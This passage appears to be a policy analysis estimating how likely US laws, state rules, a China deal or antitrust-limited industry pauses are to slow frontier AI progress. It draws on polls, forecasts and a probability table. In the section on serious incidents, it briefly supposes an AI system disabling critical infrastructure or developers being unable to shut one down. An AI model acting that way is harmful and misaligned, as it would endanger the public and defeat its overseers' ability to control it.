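| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already want Congress to act. He doubts that a strong bill could survive a veto at today's level of concern. Congress might have to weaken it so much that it would no longer be very useful.

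AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and often says that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Senator Sanders nevertheless thinks Trump may be persuadable. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders told NPR (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

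Democrats also have to agree among themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a charter for AI companies, similar to those banks need. AP found no consensus in early December on which ideas would go into a final bill.

The bills with support from both parties would mostly not restrict AI development in normal times. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors and would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A secretary who shares Trump's views would probably use that power rarely, but a later one might use it often, so the law's effect on the pace of progress could vary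 considerably between presidents.

Stricter bills have much narrower support. Besides the Sanders and Casar bill, Representative Ro Khanna plans one that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Both would have to get past the same veto.

Congress can avoid a direct fight with the president by adding AI provisions to bills he can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Leaders of both parties in the House want this year's version to restrict chip sales to China. Wiblin suggests another measure with broad appeal, requiring companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before they train more powerful ones. Members of Congress might see this as a national security measure, but if companies took a year to meet the standard, it could slow progress more than most AI safety bills.

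### State laws and preemption

States can act without Trump's signature. In November Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, also want state rules, according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). A strict law in California could matter nearly as much as a federal one, because most leading American developers are headquartered there.

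The main threat to state laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws and consider withholding funds from states that have them. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis replied that "an executive order can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026).

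Preemption also makes a federal law harder to pass. Blair Levin, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that Democrats would reject any bill that broadly overrides state laws, and that Trump was unlikely to sign one that left them in place. Another panellist, Evan Swarztrauber, thought the two sides might agree to preempt only state rules on safety testing. Such a deal would make mild testing rules more likely nationwide, but it could stop California from adopting tougher tests.

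### An agreement with China

Trump could negotiate limits with China without waiting for Congress to write them. The two governments' dialogue on AI has not yet produced a published limit on development. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei would like a deal to include tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and an option for both countries to pause together.

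The article describes a tension between seeking such a deal and trying to hold China back with export controls, and proposes trading the controls for a deal. Congress may make that trade harder, because one measure proposed for the defence bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, leaving the president less to offer. Wiblin argues, by contrast, that stronger controls would improve the American negotiating position. Either way, a bilateral limit depends on a president who has shown little interest in slowing down.

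### What the polls asked

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security". *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the rules. But Gallup did not ask which rules, so someone who cares mainly about privacy and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could have given the same answer.

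More recent polls asked about the pace of AI development. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important for the United States to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace and 2% said too slowly.

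Most Democratic and Republican voters favour stricter AI regulation. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported support of 80% among Democratic voters and 61% among Republican voters in October 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

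Support for the strictest rules depends on the wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These results can both be true because a pause that ends when AI is safe sounds milder than a stop. Opponents would bring up competition with China in a campaign, so support for a pause might fall.

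These majorities may not lead to strict rules, because similar support in early 2025 did not. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 73% of Americans at that time supported safety requirements combined with government approval before release, but Congress passed nothing of the kind. The midterms may have changed how much politicians care, because 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. However, the question combined the two subjects, and many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

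### Estimates of passage

All the available forecasts of whether AI rules will pass were made before the midterms, and most concern mild ones. In July 2026, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of action by the end of the year at 21%. A prediction market on AI legislation in 2026 stood at 32% in March, but according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a law that only barred certain uses of chatbots would meet the market's conditions.

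Two older forecasts cover longer periods. In June 2025, 18 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028, in Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025). That September, forecasters gave a 35% chance of a federal requirement for safety checks before 20 January 2029, according to a list of questions on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025). Strict limits on development would probably come with mandatory safety checks, so these forecasters presumably thought strict limits less likely than 35%. The Democratic victory should raise all these estimates, but Trump can still veto bills until he leaves office, which is the day the safety-check question closes.

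Only one estimate concerns limits on computing power. In October 2025, the play-money market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 13% chance that Congress would restrict models above a certain size or amount of compute by 3 January 2027. That now looks far too high, since less than a month is left and there is no agreement on even the milder bills.

The record of past bills also suggests that strict rules are unlikely to pass. A selective tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted law as of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Congress has passed no laws that limit AI development, but public concern was lower in that period and Republicans controlled Congress for much of it, so this record probably understates the chances in 2027.

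### How rules weaken after they pass

Even a veto-proof majority can't make a president enforce a law. In April 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, as part of a package that passed the Senate 79–18. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the delay several times while he negotiated a sale. A president who opposed a limit on AI training could similarly delay enforcing it.

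Legislators also postpone their own rules. In 2026, the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature delayed it until June. National Law Review now gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the state's rules on automated decisions.

An understaffed agency can make some rules weaker in practice and others stricter. Suppose that five companies each finish a new frontier model every two months, and that one team of evaluators needs 11 weeks to review each model, the time METR spent at Anthropic. The agency would need about seven teams to complete the 30 reviews a year. With three teams, it could finish about 13. If the law only required companies to submit reports, most would go unread and development would continue. If companies needed approval before training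 their next model, they would have to wait for reviews, and progress would slow more than Congress intended. Wiblin wants Congress to use a spending bill to increase funding for the federal AI standards centre, which would likely oversee US AI regulation.

Court challenges can delay state and federal rules. The Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws. State of AI reported in July 2026 that the task force had not yet filed any lawsuits, and suggested that Colorado's AI law and California's transparency law might be early targets. Companies could challenge a federal regulator too. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a regulator that set capability thresholds under a vague statute might lose. A judge could also suspend a threshold while the case continued.

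### Antitrust limits on voluntary agreements

Companies could try to slow down together without a law, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train models beyond a certain level, they would be agreeing not to compete on quality. This became a practical problem after Amodei's September essay, which Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) treat as the possible start of a new phase in the debate.

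Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly engineered buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. Agreements about research can also be challenged. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to conspire to do so.

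An AI agreement would have a different purpose, and a court might be more willing to accept a narrow safety standard than a general limit on capability. The companies could ask the Justice Department whether it planned to sue, but a favourable answer would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. An exemption from Congress would protect the companies much better, but it would need the president's signature.

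Companies face less antitrust risk when they lobby together for a law, share many kinds of safety research, or delay their models independently. Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to Pachocki's shared limits than to Amodei's proposed legislation, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress have not agreed among themselves to restrict competition.

### What a serious incident could change

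The most likely cause of sudden, strict rules is an AI incident that harms many people or frightens them badly. National Law Review expects no comprehensive legislation to pass without one. Wiblin thinks that winning over Trump, or enough Republicans to override him, would take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attacks. For example, an AI system might disable critical infrastructure, or developers might be unable to fully shut one down.

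Rules passed after such an event might be much less careful than the current bills. Wiblin expects politicians to need a simple message for the public, and guesses that the better-informed groups will rally around a ban on superintelligence. He also expects the typical legislator in the debate to know much less about AI than those involved now. The public or politicians might come to see interference with training as a benefit instead of a drawback. A group called Irreplaceable has already started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement drew huge crowds and persuaded the House to pass a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the United States never adopted a freeze.

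An incident might also produce narrower rules. After a cyberattack, Congress could require shutdown switches or make developers pay for the damage while still allowing training to continue. The Hugging Face attacks and the other incidents of 2026 have so far led to a voluntary accord and many bills, but no federal law.

People who want rapid progress disagree about whether moderate rules now would help prevent strict ones later. Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?* describes an argument by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment that regulation is inevitable and that delay will make it worse. On that view, a moderate law now would reduce the risk of one passed in a panic later. Sacks fears instead that mild rules will lead to strict ones, and nobody can yet test either claim on AI.

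A simple calculation shows how much the odds of strict rules depend on incidents. Suppose that there is a 25% chance of a sufficiently serious incident, that strict rules have a 30% chance of following one, and that they have a 3% chance otherwise. The total is

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3% ≈ 10%

If the chance of an incident were 50% and the chance of strict rules after one were 60%, the total chance of strict rules would be about 32%. These inputs are guesses, but debating them is more useful than debating the total alone.

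### Combining the odds

The figures below are also illustrative. Light rules cover disclosure, incident reports and tests that normally cannot stop a model. Binding tests and waiting periods let a regulator hold up a model or delay its use in research. The strictest rules limit computing for research or ban development.

| Rules in force | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of these rules | Contribution | Alternative chance of these rules | Contribution |
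|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 95% | 60% | 57% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Binding tests and waits | 80% | 30% | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| Compute limits or bans | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 100% | About 83% | 100% | 68% |

Light rules get 95% instead of 100% because progress could slow for other reasons, such as a fall in investment. The 80% reflects the small effect of a 75-day wait and the chance that tests delay some models for much longer. In the compute model, freezing all research compute would slow progress to well below 7 ECI points a year, so the strictest group gets only 15%, which allows for evasion or for progress in countries without such rules.

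The total depends mostly on the chance of the strictest rules. Moving ten percentage points from light rules to binding tests lowers the total by only 1.5 points, but moving them from light rules to compute limits or bans lowers it by 8. If light rules remain twice as likely as binding tests, and q is the chance of the strictest group, then

P(rapid) = 90% − 0.75 × q

Rapid progress stays more likely than not unless q exceeds about 53%. No published estimate of q is close to that, although forecasters have barely considered the question.

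Capability thresholds are hard to place in these groups. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes the testing powers and thresholds in Amodei's outline as close to a licence to train. Such a law would belong with binding tests if companies could meet the safety conditions within months, but it would act as a ban if nobody could meet them. A forecaster who gives such a law a 20% chance must divide that 20% between the two groups, and putting it all in one group rather than the other changes the total by 13 points.

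Rapid AI progress also makes strict rules more likely, because it raises the chance of alarming incidents that could prompt them. If AI assistance had already pushed the pace to 28 points a year when Congress acted, a law that cut the pace by two-thirds would still leave it at about 9. The 15% figure could therefore be too low for compute limits, though not for a ban that governments enforced worldwide.

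The timing of strict rules also matters, because the 15% assumes they cover most of the forecast period. If the veto held until January 2029 and a ban then stopped all progress, the frontier would already have gained 28 points over 2027 and 2028 at its recent pace. It would therefore still average 7 points a year from 2027 to 2030.
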